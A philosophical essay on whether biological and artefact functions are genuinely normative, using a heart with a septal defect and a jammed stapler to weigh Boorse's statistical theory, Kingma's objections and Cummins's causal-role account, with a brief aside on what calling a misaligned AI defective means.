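# Is functional normativity genuine? Malfunction, proper function and what it means to call an AI defective

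## Functions, malfunctions and three senses of "normative"

A thing's function is what it is for, as distinct from the other things it happens to do. Hearts are for pumping blood and staplers are for fastening paper, and people say that either one malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. Biologists, doctors and engineers talk this way without trouble, but philosophers have argued over it for more than half a century, because "supposed to" seems to imply a standard, and it is not obvious what could set a standard for a piece of muscle. Some philosophers think hearts really are subject to such a standard. Others think that saying a heart malfunctions is a convenient way of saying that it differs from most hearts or lacks some effect they usually have.

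In the Middle Ages, *functio* meant the exercise of a public office, as Krohs (2023) recounts in *Function*, and the biological use dates from the sixteenth century. An office is a role in a larger body, and expectations come with it. A mayor who neglects the town is still the mayor, so the townspeople can complain. Krohs likewise holds that an organ that does not fulfil its function still has that function, and so falls short. But organs are not appointed to their functions, and much of the dispute is about whether anything in nature can take the place of the appointment.

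### Two broken things

A wall of muscle, the septum, separates the left and right sides of the heart. Some children are born with a hole in it, which doctors call a septal defect, or "a hole in the heart", as Boston Children's Hospital's *What is a septal defect?* explains. The right side of a healthy heart sends blood to the lungs to pick up oxygen, and the left side sends it to the body. A hole usually lets some of the blood returning from the lungs leak from left to right and go straight back to them. The heart and lungs then have to work harder, and the health publisher EBSCO lists heart failure as a possible result. A patient guide, *Types of Holes in the Heart*, describes blood crossing the hole between the lower chambers instead of flowing "out to the body as it should". The dispute about functional normativity concerns words like this "should", although nobody reads it here as a philosophical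 commitment.

In *Functions From Regulation*, Schroeder (2004) describes a stapler on his desk that is loaded with staples but will not staple. It is not doing what it is supposed to do, and Schroeder notes that people might call it defective, misshapen, misaligned or inadequate to its task. He also gives the everyday explanation, that somebody designed it to fasten sheets of paper. No such explanation is available for the heart, at least in a biology without a designer, so an account of function that suits one may fail for the other.

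Hearts and staplers both do many things that are not their function. A heart makes a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but a heart that pumped silently would be no worse. A stapler can hold down a pile of letters. Any theory of function needs a principle for separating what a thing is for from what it merely happens to do. Voltaire mocked people who had no such principle and could therefore claim that noses exist to hold up glasses.

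Philosophers also distinguish a kind of thing, or type, from one instance of it, or token. "The human heart pumps blood to the lungs and the body" is about the type, and it stays true when a particular heart does the job badly or has stopped. Philosophers often speak of a proper function, meaning a function that a thing keeps even when it cannot perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the case of a man called Joe, whose pineal gland could have the function of secreting melatonin, a hormone, even though it cannot secrete any. The standard for how a thing should work cannot always come from its own past performance. Joe's gland may once have worked, but the child's heart, which had a hole from birth, never kept the two streams of blood apart.

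A malfunction is a failure that comes from the thing's own condition and not from its surroundings. Schroeder specifies that his stapler is loaded, because an empty one will not fasten anything either, though nothing is wrong with it. The same is true of a good stapler pressed against a steel plate, or a healthy heart that has too little blood to pump because the patient has bled heavily. To tell malfunctions from other failures, we need some prior idea of the thing's function. If a stapler jams on thirty sheets, we can't tell from the bent staple alone whether the stapler is faulty or the stack is too thick. That depends on whether the stapler was for stacks of thirty.

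### Failure as the test of a theory

A planet whose regular orbit becomes unstable does nothing wrong. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, goes further and denies that the planet properly *does* anything; it only undergoes what the laws of nature bring about. A heart that stops pumping seems different. Barandiaran identifies two features of functional talk that talk of orbits lacks. A part can satisfy a norm or fail to, and it can do its work better or worse. The second feature involves evaluation as well as ranking, since ranking hearts by how well they pump already evaluates them, whereas one can rank stones by weight without thinking the heavy ones superior.

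Barandiaran draws a test from this that many writers on function share. If nothing could count as failing, calling pumping the heart's *function* would add nothing to saying that it pumps. A theory of function should therefore allow a thing to operate and still count as malfunctioning, on grounds that are not arbitrary. The heart with a hole suits this test well because it still pumps at every beat, but some of the blood goes the wrong way.

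The planet can also be said to fail relative to someone's plans. If the European Space Agency plans to use its orbit to send a spacecraft towards a comet, an unstable orbit is a bad orbit for the agency. Barandiaran accepts this but replies that the standard comes from the agency's project rather than the planet, while a natural function belongs in some way to the thing that has it. He cites the philosopher Tyler Burge, for whom a natural norm is a level of performance adequate to fulfil a function. Such a norm helps to explain things and holds whatever attitude anyone takes towards it.

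This answer fits the stapler awkwardly. On Barandiaran's own view, the functions of artefacts also come from outside, from the people who design, use and repair them, so the stapler is more like the useful planet than the heart. Yet a jammed stapler seems broken in a way that a wandering planet does not. An obvious possible explanation is that somebody made the stapler for a purpose, though this cannot be what makes a heart defective.

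The test is not neutral either, because it assumes that a theory must preserve the impression that hearts go wrong. Krohs notes that talk of dysfunction drops out altogether on a well-known account proposed by the philosopher Robert Cummins in 1975, which defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. Some readers will call that a fatal flaw in the account, while others will conclude that there was never any dysfunction to explain. Biology would lose something by giving up the notion, since researchers often find out what a part does by studying cases in which it fails, although they could presumably study the same cases under the description "hearts that differ from other hearts in the following way".

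### Three things "normative" can mean

Biologists say that livers are well-formed or malformed, that fawns hide well or poorly, and that ants miscalculate the route home. Bauer (2015) collects these examples and describes them all as measuring something in nature against a standard. Philosophers summarize such talk by saying that functions are "normative", which can mean at least three things. The stapler is a low-stakes example for distinguishing them.

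The weakest claim is that something departs from a usual or expected pattern. Suppose 999 out of a thousand staplers of the same model drive a staple through two sheets when someone presses them, and one does not. It doesn't follow that anything has gone wrong, since a stapler that runs for fifty years without jamming also departs from the pattern. People speak of statistical norms, so it isn't a mistake to call this claim "normative", but nobody in the debate needs to deny it.

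Someone might mean instead that there is a standard, "fastens sheets when pressed", and that this stapler fails it. Philosophers call this formal normativity, which Baker describes in *The Varieties of Normativity* as the normativity of any standard that one can meet or fall short of. His examples include the rules of chess, ancient honour codes and the standards of beauty in the Miss America pageant. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, mention board games and social clubs. Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, goes back to the older sense of "norm", a yardstick or builder's square that one holds other things up against. A shopping list is also a norm in this sense. A thing can fail a standard without departing from a pattern. If a factory puts the spring in backwards on an entire run, every stapler in the run fails to staple, though none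 differs from the others.

Standards of this sort are easy to invent, however. Anyone can write down "staplers are to be blue", and a grey stapler will fall short of it. So the claim that functions are formally normative is worth arguing about only if it means that certain facts (about the makers of the stapler, say, or about the ancestry of a heart or the body around it) make one standard the thing's own, and not just one that an onlooker chose to apply. Most theories of function that allow for malfunction try to say which facts these are.

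In the strongest sense, called authoritative normativity, a standard gives someone a real reason to act or respond. Baker explains the contrast by asking what happens when a person ignores a standard. Someone who ignores the rules of chess, or even breaks them on purpose, need not be making a mistake, but someone who ignores the requirements of morality or sound reasoning arguably is. An office worker who has to bind a report in the next five minutes surely has a reason to fix a jammed stapler, but perhaps that reason comes entirely from the need to bind the report. If the same stapler were in a skip on its way to the furnace, it would still fail to do what staplers are for, but it would be much harder to find anybody with a reason to do something about it. Philosophers disagree about whether a function ever provides a reason of its own, beyond the needs of whoever depends on the thing.

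A standard can apply regardless of what anyone wants and still lack authority. The rules of chess forbid moving a bishop straight up the board even for a player who does not care about them, but as Baker points out, this does not make the rules authoritative. So even if Burge is right that a heart's standard holds whatever anyone's attitude to it, that does not settle whether the standard gives anyone reasons. Authoritative standards are easier to recognise in examples than to define, and Baker admits that nobody has a tidy definition of authority. The usual explanations rely on words such as "mistake", or on emphasis, as in the claim that authoritative standards *really* tell people what to do.

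The labels add to the confusion. Finlay lists several, and some writers reserve "genuine" or "true" for the authoritative kind of normativity and call the formal kind "pseudo". In that vocabulary, the question whether functional normativity is genuine is only about authority, and the answer could be no even though the stapler fails a real standard. Finlay doubts that formal normativity is a fake version of something else. An examiner who marks an answer wrong means that it is wrong by the marking scheme, and is not pretending that the candidate has violated some weightier demand.

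### Deflationists and normativists

A deflationist holds either that people who talk of malfunction are reporting only departures or causal facts, or that they should stop talking that way. A normativist holds that functions set real standards, with or without authority. Both can accept that the jammed stapler is unusual and that its spring is in backwards. They disagree about whether the stapler also fails a standard of its own. Normativists also disagree with each other about whether that failure gives anyone a reason.

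Because "normative" has all these senses, the two sides can easily misunderstand each other. Some philosophers hope to use the functions of parts of the brain to explain how thoughts can be about things. When they call functions normative, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they generally mean just that malfunction is possible. They regard functional norms as descriptive, and may well all agree that no "ought" follows from a statement of function without further premises. A deflationist who takes the word as a claim about authority will object that no mechanism or evolutionary history could place a heart under an obligation. The objection is fair, but these philosophers do not hold the view it targets. Likewise, a normativist may take "there are no norms in nature" to mean that nothing is wrong with the child, when the deflationist has not denied the hole, the leak or the risk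 of heart failure.

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies wants to do without norms in biology altogether. His opponents include Ruth Millikan, who bases functions on the history of selection. A reviewer of his *Norms of Nature* in Metapsychology finds it odd to think of these opponents as longing for norms that have nothing to do with human beings, but grants that Davies has challenged them to explain what kind of normativity a history of reproductive success is meant to create.

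A real disagreement remains once the misunderstandings are cleared up. Suppose both sides set authority aside and agree on every physical and historical fact about the child's heart, including the size of the hole, how rare it is and what the hearts of the child's ancestors did. The deflationist says that "malfunction" is shorthand for some of those facts. The normativist says that some of them fix a standard, and that by this standard the heart gets something wrong and is not merely different. If the normativist already calls the standard descriptive, the two views can look very close, and it takes a worked-out theory to tell whether they still differ. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini still ask whether functions can distinguish what a trait does from what it ought to do.

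AI researchers call a system misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from a stated target, usually what its developers or users intend. Calling such a system defective may mean only that it departs from that target, or also that the system itself fails a standard. A further question is whether any such standard gives someone a reason to act.

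## Malfunction as departure from the statistical norm

Perhaps a malfunctioning heart is just one that does its work worse than most. Few hearts, for example, have a hole large enough to send much of the blood the wrong way. The best-known theory of this kind is the philosopher Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) presents it as a theory of disease, but he uses "disease" as broadly as the American medical nomenclature of the time, which listed broken bones and gunshot wounds. He defines a disease as an internal state that makes some part of the body do its job less well than usual, so his theory is also a theory of malfunction.

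Rarity alone does not determine whether a condition is a disease. Red hair is unusual but healthy, while tooth decay is a disease that nearly everyone gets. Boorse therefore looks only at how well parts perform their functions, so he must define function without relying on the idea of health.

### How the theory works

Boorse compares an individual organism with a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of one species, such as girls aged seven to nine. The class has to be this narrow because being unable to walk means something is wrong with an adult but not with a baby.

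Boorse then defines functions for that class. Organisms are goal-directed in that they adjust to changes around them in ways that keep leading to the same result. Their goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds that let muscles contract, and contracting muscles let an animal catch its prey. Boorse puts the individual's survival and reproduction at the top. A part's function is its statistically typical contribution to those two goals, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump. Flukes don't count, because the contribution must be typical. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so avoids a passing car, defence against cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails. The lens of the human eye has the function of focusing light even in people whose cataracts prevent it from doing so, because the function is defined by what is typical of the class.

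For Boorse, a part works normally if it is ready to perform its functions, when the occasion arises, at a level within or above the central range for the class. A haemophiliac who never gets cut still has a disease, because his blood is not ready to clot. A distance runner's unusually good heart is not diseased, because Boorse counts only shortfalls. An overactive thyroid gland does fall short, because he takes its function to be secreting the right amount of hormone, and it does that badly.

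Boorse calls the theory value-free because each step depends on facts about what parts do and how often. Calling something a disease does not imply that it is bad for the person or that doctors should treat it. Short-sightedness is a disease even when it benefits a man by keeping him out of the infantry. Likewise, whether a hen is healthy is a biological question, whatever the farmer wants from her. Boorse writes of distinguishing "the way X does function from the way it ought to", but this "ought" refers to a composite portrait of the typical member of the class, which he says is an ideal only in the statistical sense. If he is right, a heart can fall short of a standard that consists entirely of facts about what hearts do.

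### A thousand hearts and a toxin

In an invented example, physiologists measure the hearts of 1,000 men in their early forties, using output at rest as a rough measure of how efficiently each heart does its job. The average output is 5 litres a minute, the lowest is 3.5 and the highest is 6.5. The physiologists agree to count the lowest 2.5% as malfunctioning, which is 25 hearts, all pumping less than 4 litres a minute.

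A toxin then gets into the water and cuts every heart's output by 40%. The average falls to 3 litres and the strongest heart now pumps 3.9, so by the old line all 1,000 hearts are malfunctioning. But if the physiologists take a new sample, the line falls to 2.4 litres. The same 25 hearts are at the bottom, because a proportional cut doesn't change their order. The other 975 count as normal, although their owners may struggle to climb stairs.

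Drawing the line at a fixed distance below the average gives an even stranger result. The old line was 1 litre below the average, and 1 litre below the new average is 2 litres. Even the weakest heart still pumps 2.1 litres, so no heart would count as malfunctioning after the toxin, including those that did before it.

Boorse admits that his basic definition leaves out some diseases that everyone has, such as lung irritation from polluted air, and he suggests an extra clause to cover them. If something in the environment limits a part's ability to function, that is a disease however many people have it. The clause gives the right answer about the toxin, but applying it requires knowing what the hearts could do without the toxin, which a ranking of their outputs doesn't show. The clause also doesn't help when the cause is internal, and Boorse accepts that on his view there cannot be a universal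 genetic disease. If everyone had inherited hearts that were 40% weaker, those hearts would be normal, even if they matched the poisoned ones in every measurement. For the same reason, he cannot count the ordinary decline of old age as disease when its cause is internal, though some medical authors do.

Another reply is to sample over a longer time. Boorse comes close to this when he describes diseases as failures "to get as far as the rest of the species has been for millennia". Suppose the physiologists pool the 1,000 poisoned hearts with 1,000 from each of the 99 generations before them. The poisoned hearts are then 1% of the pool, and practically all of them fall in the lowest 2.5%. But if the toxin lasts for three of the hundred generations, poisoned hearts make up 3% of the pool, so some of them must fall above the 2.5% cutoff and count as normal.

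The physiologists could go back further, but Boorse relies on a species' design staying much the same, which he says happens only on "all but evolutionary time scales". The sample must cover a period long enough to dilute the epidemic and short enough to exclude ancestors with a different sort of heart. The outputs themselves do not determine how long that period should be. Other philosophers would ask instead what effect hearts were selected for, which does not depend on how many hearts have that effect now.

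Hausman (2014) thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth and offers what he calls friendly amendments. On his version, a part is pathological when its efficiency is well below what is statistically normal for the reference class in a "benchmark environment". If the benchmark includes clean water, the poisoned hearts are below normal whenever the sample is taken. But once everybody drinks the contaminated water, clean water is no longer usual, so it must be the benchmark for some reason other than its present frequency.

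Casini (2017), in *Malfunctions and teleology*, reviews repairs by Boorse, Hausman and several others, and finds them all inadequate. He argues that a trait's function depends on how it *would* behave in the relevant situations, which statistics about how such traits typically behave cannot capture. The poisoned hearts fit his argument, since both the environmental clause and the benchmark depend on how a heart would perform in conditions that no longer exist. Similarly, Boorse's haemophiliac has a disease because of what his blood would do after a cut. The theory's verdicts may still be correct, but if Casini is right, the correct ones rest partly on judgements about which situations matter.

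### Which hearts to compare

Someone has to choose a reference class before performance can be ranked within it. In *What is it to be healthy?*, Elselijn Kingma (2007) argues that this choice undermines Boorse's claim to be value-free. She imagines a reference class made up only of very heavy drinkers. Damaged livers would be typical of that class, so they would count as healthy under Boorse's theory. Boorse cannot exclude the class on the grounds that heavy drinkers are ill, because he would then be using health to define health. He needs some independent fact that justifies classes based on age and sex but not on drinking.

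Boorse defines a reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma tests each part of that definition. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people form a natural class and queen bees don't, though a queen bee surely shouldn't be compared with workers. Requiring uniformity doesn't rule out a class of people with the same genetic syndrome, since they can resemble each other very closely. If "design" means what the genes specify, it includes Down's syndrome as much as maleness.

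Kingma shows why the choice of reference classes matters by describing a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory counts homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, although he insists that this does not make it bad or something to treat. On the rival theory, homosexuality is normal. Kingma argues that no empirical fact favours one set of classes over the other, so Boorse's choice of classes settles whether homosexuality is a disease before he looks at any statistics.

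Kingma expects Boorse to reply that age and sex are the classes that the concept of disease involves, and that although medicine might have taken an interest in some other concept, this does not make the concept of disease value-laden. She quotes his 1997 remark that choosing wood over concrete for a house is an evaluative choice but does not make the concept of wood value-laden. Kingma accepts this, but thinks it leaves Boorse with the smaller claim that the theory is value-free once somebody has fixed the classes.

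Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, reports that Boorse has also called the objection no cause for worry, because there are no examples of clinicians choosing different classes. Binney replies that the problem is real. For instance, doctors who assess bone density in children also take account of puberty and body size.

Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, tries to supply the missing principle. As Kingma understands him, he rules out a class if the feature that defines it is what lowers its members' chances of survival. This excludes the class of people with diabetes, but Kingma replies, in a paper also called *A note on being healthy*, that it allows the class of people with glucose in their urine. Diabetes causes both the glucose and the harm, so the glucose is not what lowers their chances of survival, and their condition counts as normal for the class.

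Kingma's argument doesn't show that the choice of reference classes must be a moral one. Physiologists might prefer age and sex because these predict so much about how a body works. That is a reasonable ground, but predictive power comes in degrees, and some syndromes also predict a great deal about a body.

### Where to draw the line

In the invented sample, heart number 25 malfunctions and heart number 26 does not, though they may differ by a teaspoonful a minute. Boorse agrees that the cut-off "can only be conventionally chosen", as with any continuous measurement. He thinks the choice seldom matters, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. But according to an abstract in the booklet for EASPLS (2016), a workshop on the philosophy of the life sciences, he cannot draw a clear boundary without bringing in subjective and arbitrary considerations.

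A blurred boundary is a fairly mild problem, since many useful distinctions have one. A fixed percentage is worse, because if the weakest 2.5% of hearts count as malfunctioning, 25 in every thousand will malfunction even where doctors have brought the weakest heart up to 4.9 litres. A fixed distance below the average avoids this, but somebody has to choose the distance, and they might allow a smaller shortfall in hearts than in noses because hearts matter more to us. In a footnote, Boorse allows that if this suggestion is correct, even his concept of health may be "value-laden in this minimal way", but he adds that one could keep the concept value-free and say that doctors treat some normal conditions.

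*The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* defends a way to draw the line between normal function and dysfunction without arbitrary decisions or social values. On this account, facts determine which states are biological dysfunctions, and a clinical perspective then narrows these down to diseases. For hearts, one such fact might be the output below which other organs are harmed. But that output would matter because of its effect on those organs, and it would matter just as much if half the population fell below it.

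### "Functions poorly" as a place in a ranking

A deflationist can accept that the cut-off is conventional, because the ranking is still a matter of fact. In an abstract for the Konrad Lorenz Institute's *Comparative Philosophy of Technical Artifacts and Biological Organisms* (2006), Maarten Franssen reports that Boorse, in 2002, and Ulrich Krohs, in 2004, both took this route, recasting words such as "malfunctioning" and "functions poorly" as purely descriptive claims about relative performance. On this reading, "his heart functions poorly" resembles "he is short for his age", which compares a boy's height with that of his peers without implying that his height is wrong.

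Krohs may not be such a thorough deflationist. Krohs (2009), in *Functions as based on a concept of general design*, bases functions on the role a design plays in an organism's development and claims to keep "the normative aspect of function ascriptions". The two positions are compatible if that aspect is only the possibility of performing badly.

On the descriptive reading, whether a heart malfunctions depends on how other hearts perform. Suppose the people with the 500 strongest hearts move abroad and the physiologists rank only the hearts that remain. The lowest 2.5% are now 12 or 13 hearts, so about half of the original 25 now count as functioning normally, although they have not changed. A larger sample would make such reclassification less likely, but a heart's status would still depend on other hearts. Barandiaran reports a related criticism, that comparative statistics have no causal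 effect within the organism and so cannot help to explain how it works. He prefers to look at how the organism maintains itself.

Boorse has a partial answer. A doctor can diagnose an inflamed pancreas only if she is confident that the patient is enough like other people to have a pancreas near the stomach that secretes the usual enzymes. Comparing the patient with others therefore provides good evidence of what has gone wrong. But it doesn't follow that malfunction consists in comparing badly with others, and the toxin example suggests that it doesn't.

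### Survival and reproduction

A heart that pumps 3.5 litres a minute and one that pumps 6.5 are equally far from the average, so we can't call one worse on statistical grounds alone. Boorse decides which is worse by the effect on survival and reproduction. He says this keeps the theory value-free, because whether a part contributes to a given goal is an empirical question. But he also says that an organism's highest goals are partly indeterminate and that "a biologist's interests" must settle them. The same behaviour may help an animal to survive, spread its genes and keep an ecosystem in balance, and Boorse expects geneticists and ecologists to focus on different goals. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because those are the goals used in physiology textbooks. An ecologist who wants to know what stops deer from stripping a forest might rank weak hearts above strong ones, because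 wolves can catch the deer that have them more easily.

Boorse can repeat here that choosing wood does not make the concept of wood evaluative, a remark Kingma took from Boorse's defence of his choice of goals. It fairly answers anyone who accuses him of hiding moral values in physiology. It also means that the statistics can be used to rank hearts as better or worse only after somebody has specified the goal by which to judge them.

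The two goals can also conflict, so the theory needs a way to combine them. *Survival, reproduction, and functional efficiency* considers using biological fitness as the common measure. On that measure, hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome would not count as a disorder, presumably because the cancers often develop after people have had their children. Without fitness, it is unclear how to weigh survival against reproduction using only natural facts.

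Some newer accounts keep the idea of typical or regular contributions but change other parts of the theory. Dong and Piccinini deny that a system must be goal-directed for its parts to have functions, and describe a view on which functions are regular contributions by a type of trait to an organism's goals. In The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini claims that this kind of account yields a robust notion of malfunction and even a proper rate of functioning, which is the rate needed to meet the organism's goals in the circumstances. He concedes that his earlier version had a flaw. This kind of account handles the toxin case well. If 3 litres a minute is too little to keep a man alive and active, his heart is pumping too slowly, however many other hearts do the same. But the requirement then comes from the goals, and the statistics only help to identify what hearts contribute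 to them.

*Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) relies on typicality without restricting the goals to survival and reproduction. On this account, a part's function is a typical way in which parts of its type contribute to a larger system's ability to perform some activity. Hearts typically help the body circulate blood, but they also typically help it make sounds that a doctor can hear through a stethoscope. Both contributions are equally typical, so if only pumping is the heart's function, something other than typicality must rule out making sounds.

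## Functions as contributions to what a system can do

On the causal-role account, which Cummins defends in *Functional Analysis* (1975), a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it. Whether making sounds is a function of the heart therefore depends on what someone is trying to explain. Physiologists who explain how the body moves oxygen around mention the heart's pumping and leave out its sounds. The part need not help the organism survive, and it doesn't matter what most parts of the same kind do or what their ancestors did.

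Cummins thinks a heart's function explains how the body is able to circulate its blood. He was arguing against philosophers such as Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who assumed that a part's function explains why the part is there. Their assumption works for an ordinary sundial, because somebody put the upright piece there to cast a shadow that shows the time. But suppose the upright piece is a chunk of masonry that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it ever since. Its shadow shows the time, but that isn't why the stone is there. Cummins thinks hearts are like the fallen stone in this respect, since nobody put them in place.

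### Cummins's definition

Cummins states his definition with blanks for two verbs, φ and ψ. If *x* is a part and *s* is the system that contains it, the definition amounts to this:

> The function of *x* in *s* is to φ, relative to an analysis *A* of how *s* is able to ψ, if and only if (1) *x* can φ in *s*, and (2) *A* appropriately and adequately explains *s*'s ability to ψ, partly by citing *x*'s ability to φ in *s*.

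Cummins gives the example of an assembly line. The line is the containing system, and its ability to make a product is the capacity to be explained. The analysis breaks this capacity down into simpler ones and shows how they combine, much as a flow chart does. Each worker must be able to do the task that the analysis assigns to that point on the line. A worker may also be able to whistle, but whistling isn't the worker's function there, because it doesn't help explain how the line makes the product.

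For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system and ψ is carrying oxygen, food and waste around the body. The analysis divides this job among the parts: the heart pushes the blood, the vessels channel it, and substances pass in and out through the capillary walls. The heart can pump, and the analysis cites that ability, so pumping is its function relative to this analysis. People usually omit "relative to this analysis" because, according to Cummins, everyone takes the same background for granted, which is also why "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong.

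Cummins uses "capacity" to mean a property like solubility. Sugar in a dry packet is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, a heart has the capacity to pump even between beats because it would contract if the next signal arrived.

### A heart that cannot pump

Clause (1) implies that if a heart can't pump, pumping isn't its function. But a malfunctioning heart was supposed to be one that has the function of pumping and can't perform it because of its own condition. On Cummins's definition, no heart can meet both requirements. A heart that has stopped for good no longer has the function of pumping, so it isn't failing at that function. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that pumping is clearly still the purpose of a diseased heart that can't pump.

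The child's heart still pumps despite the hole in it, so it has the function of pumping. In most hearts, the septum keeps the two streams of blood apart. The child's septum can't do this, so this isn't its function. On this account, the child's heart isn't defective. Its septum just lacks a function that the septum has in most hearts.

Conley (2023) points out in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* that we can't solve the problem by saying the heart malfunctions because it pumps badly. The problem returns once we specify how well the heart is supposed to pump. A heart that can pump only 3 litres a minute doesn't have the function of pumping 5, and if its function is to pump 3, it performs that function perfectly.

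Cummins knew that people describe broken things as having functions. In a footnote, he allows that someone could properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents, even though it can't, if they meant what its designer intended. He sets such cases aside because the things scientists most want to analyse, such as brains and societies, either have no designer or can't be understood by consulting one. According to Conley, Boorse similarly said in 2002 that a can opener that can't open cans may have the typical or intended function of opening them, but doesn't have that function without qualification.

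Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, argues that functions can't be dispositions like fragility, because normative statements make sense only for functions. A stapler that won't staple is a bad stapler, but a glass is no worse for surviving a fall. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, makes the related point that a causal explanation of a steam engine shows what it can do, but not which of those things is its proper function. Both points are convincing about artefacts, but a deflationist can say that the makers' purposes supply what the causal explanation leaves out. Hearts have no makers, so the same points don't show that anything is missing from a causal explanation of the heart.

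### Too many functions

Critics also complain that Cummins's definition assigns functions too freely, and he anticipates a version of this complaint. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, these sounds combine into a general noise, and the heart makes that noise throb. The definition might therefore seem to make this a function of the heart. Cummins replies that this analysis is hardly worth giving, since it explains one noise by other noises. An analysis is more appropriate when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. For example, it would be interesting to learn how components that only store ones and zeros could together solve logic problems. He admits that analyses can be more or less appropriate, and that talk of functions makes correspondingly more or less sense.

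This reply doesn't deal with diagnosis. A patient, a stethoscope and a doctor together form a system that can detect a leaking valve. The heart makes a sound, the stethoscope carries it, and the doctor compares it with sounds she learned to recognise in training. Detecting disease is a much more sophisticated ability than thumping, so this analysis does well by Cummins's own test. Cummins might accept this, since he says in another footnote that calling the heart a noise-maker wouldn't even sound odd if we were explaining a psychological capacity that depended on its noise.

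The definition's implications for the hole in the child's heart are harder to accept. A doctor would cite the leak through the hole to explain how the child could develop heart failure. Since the definition doesn't limit ψ to capacities that are good for the system, the hole's function relative to this analysis is to let blood through. The definition also doesn't count the heart as malfunctioning.

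Davies tries to make the account stricter by requiring a hierarchy in which the parts give the system a higher-level capacity, as Ed Brandon explains in his Metapsychology review of *Norms of Nature*. This is meant to rule out the claims that clouds have the function of watering plants, since the water cycle isn't a hierarchy, and that Uranus has the function of disturbing Neptune's orbit. But much of the world is organised hierarchically, so Davies has to accept more functions than most people would. His requirement doesn't obviously stop making heart sounds from counting as a function, since hearts are parts of patients and patients are parts of hospitals.

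Biologists have disputed how freely to assign functions. Davini (2022) reports in *Function Pluralism in Biology* that ENCODE, a consortium that catalogues the functional elements of human DNA, classed 80% of the genome as functional, while the Human Genome Project's estimates come to less than 15%. Critics replied that ENCODE had used "function" much too liberally by counting any stretch of DNA that a cell transcribes as functional. Cummins's definition is stricter, because it requires that the transcription help explain some capacity of the cell or organism. But it doesn't specify which capacities are worth explaining, so a researcher interested in enough of them could use it to find functions for a lot of DNA.

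Extra functions do little harm as long as everyone says which analysis they are using. They are a bigger problem for defining malfunction as the lack of a causal role. A heart too quiet to hear through a stethoscope lacks a role that other hearts play in diagnosis, but surely nothing is wrong with it.

### Judging a heart by its type

An obvious repair is to assign the function to hearts in general. A heart that can't pump then still has the function of pumping, because it is a heart and hearts pump. Conley attributes a view of this kind to Piccinini, who bases the functions of malfunctioning parts partly on those of parts of the same type that work well. Dong and Piccinini explain that looking beyond the individual is tempting because it seems difficult to account for malfunction adequately in terms of what a single trait contributes.

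This repair needs a way to tell which things are hearts. If a heart is whatever pumps blood, a stopped heart isn't a heart, so it can't inherit a function from hearts. (Davies uses a similar argument to claim that malfunctions are impossible on selection theories too.) We could instead classify parts by their structure or descent. But descent groups an ostrich's wings with those of other birds, most of which can fly, so every ostrich's wings would wrongly count as malfunctioning. Comparing ostriches only with ostriches and canaries only with canaries avoids this, and still counts a canary's broken wing as malfunctioning. But we would then need a reason to sort wings by species rather than, say, by whether they are broken. This is essentially Kingma's problem about reference classes.

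Perhaps biologists can solve this problem by sorting wings by species, which is not arbitrary. The standard would then depend on objects rather than on whoever studies them, but mostly on *other* objects. A heart that cannot pump would be defective because it resembles hearts that can. If the toxin in the water weakened every heart, the weak hearts could not inherit the function of pumping well, because no other hearts would pump well. A defender could appeal to past hearts, but would then need to explain why those hearts set the standard.

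The causal-role account also loses some of its appeal if a stopped heart gets its function from other people's hearts. The account was attractive because a heart's function helps to explain what its owner's body can do. A stopped heart's function can't explain how its owner's body circulates blood, because that body doesn't circulate blood.

### Letting a discipline set the standard

In 2002, the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle proposed that the goals of a scientific discipline set the standard a part must meet. Physiologists want to explain how bodies keep working, so a heart that doesn't pump falls short by the standard of physiology. They can say this without knowing the heart's history or believing that nature intended anything. The proposal also explains why we ignore most of the roles that Cummins's definition allows, since those roles don't matter to the goals of any discipline.

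But disciplines may care about different things. Fagerberg and Garson describe the view that a cardiologist who says the heart's function is pumping and a pulmonologist (a lung specialist) who says it is bringing nutrients to cells can both be right. They reject this view, holding that only the most immediate activity, pumping, is the heart's function. The two doctors disagree only mildly, because the heart brings nutrients to cells *by* pumping. But suppose a group of researchers studies only how doctors diagnose disease from sounds. By their discipline's standard, a strong but silent heart would be defective, while a physiologist would find it excellent. On Hardcastle's proposal, neither side is mistaken about the heart.

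Hearts failed long before there were any physiologists, but this doesn't defeat the proposal, because people can apply a standard to earlier times, as when they measure an ancient wall with a modern ruler. The wall's length is a fact about the wall, but the person measuring it chooses to do so and chooses the units. Likewise, whether a heart does what physiologists are interested in is a fact about the heart, but it is their interest that makes this a standard. The heart is then in much the same position as the planet whose orbit is bad for the European Space Agency.

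### Able to pump under which conditions?

Conley thinks philosophers gave up on malfunction too quickly, because "can pump" is incomplete without specifying the conditions. A doctor can consistently tell a patient that his heart can't pump efficiently but that medication will fix it. His heart can't pump efficiently under ordinary conditions, but it can if something restores the right ratio between its strength and his blood pressure. So it can satisfy clause (1) and still malfunction.

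A good stapler fastens paper if someone loads it and presses it. The stapler with its spring in backwards would do so if someone also turned the spring round. Both need the same three things (staples, pressure and a spring that faces the right way), but the good stapler already has its spring in place. Conley treats abilities related in this way as one family and picks out one member as the privileged ability, which here would be the ability to staple when loaded and pressed. A thing is dysfunctional if it has the function but needs more conditions to be met than the privileged ability does.

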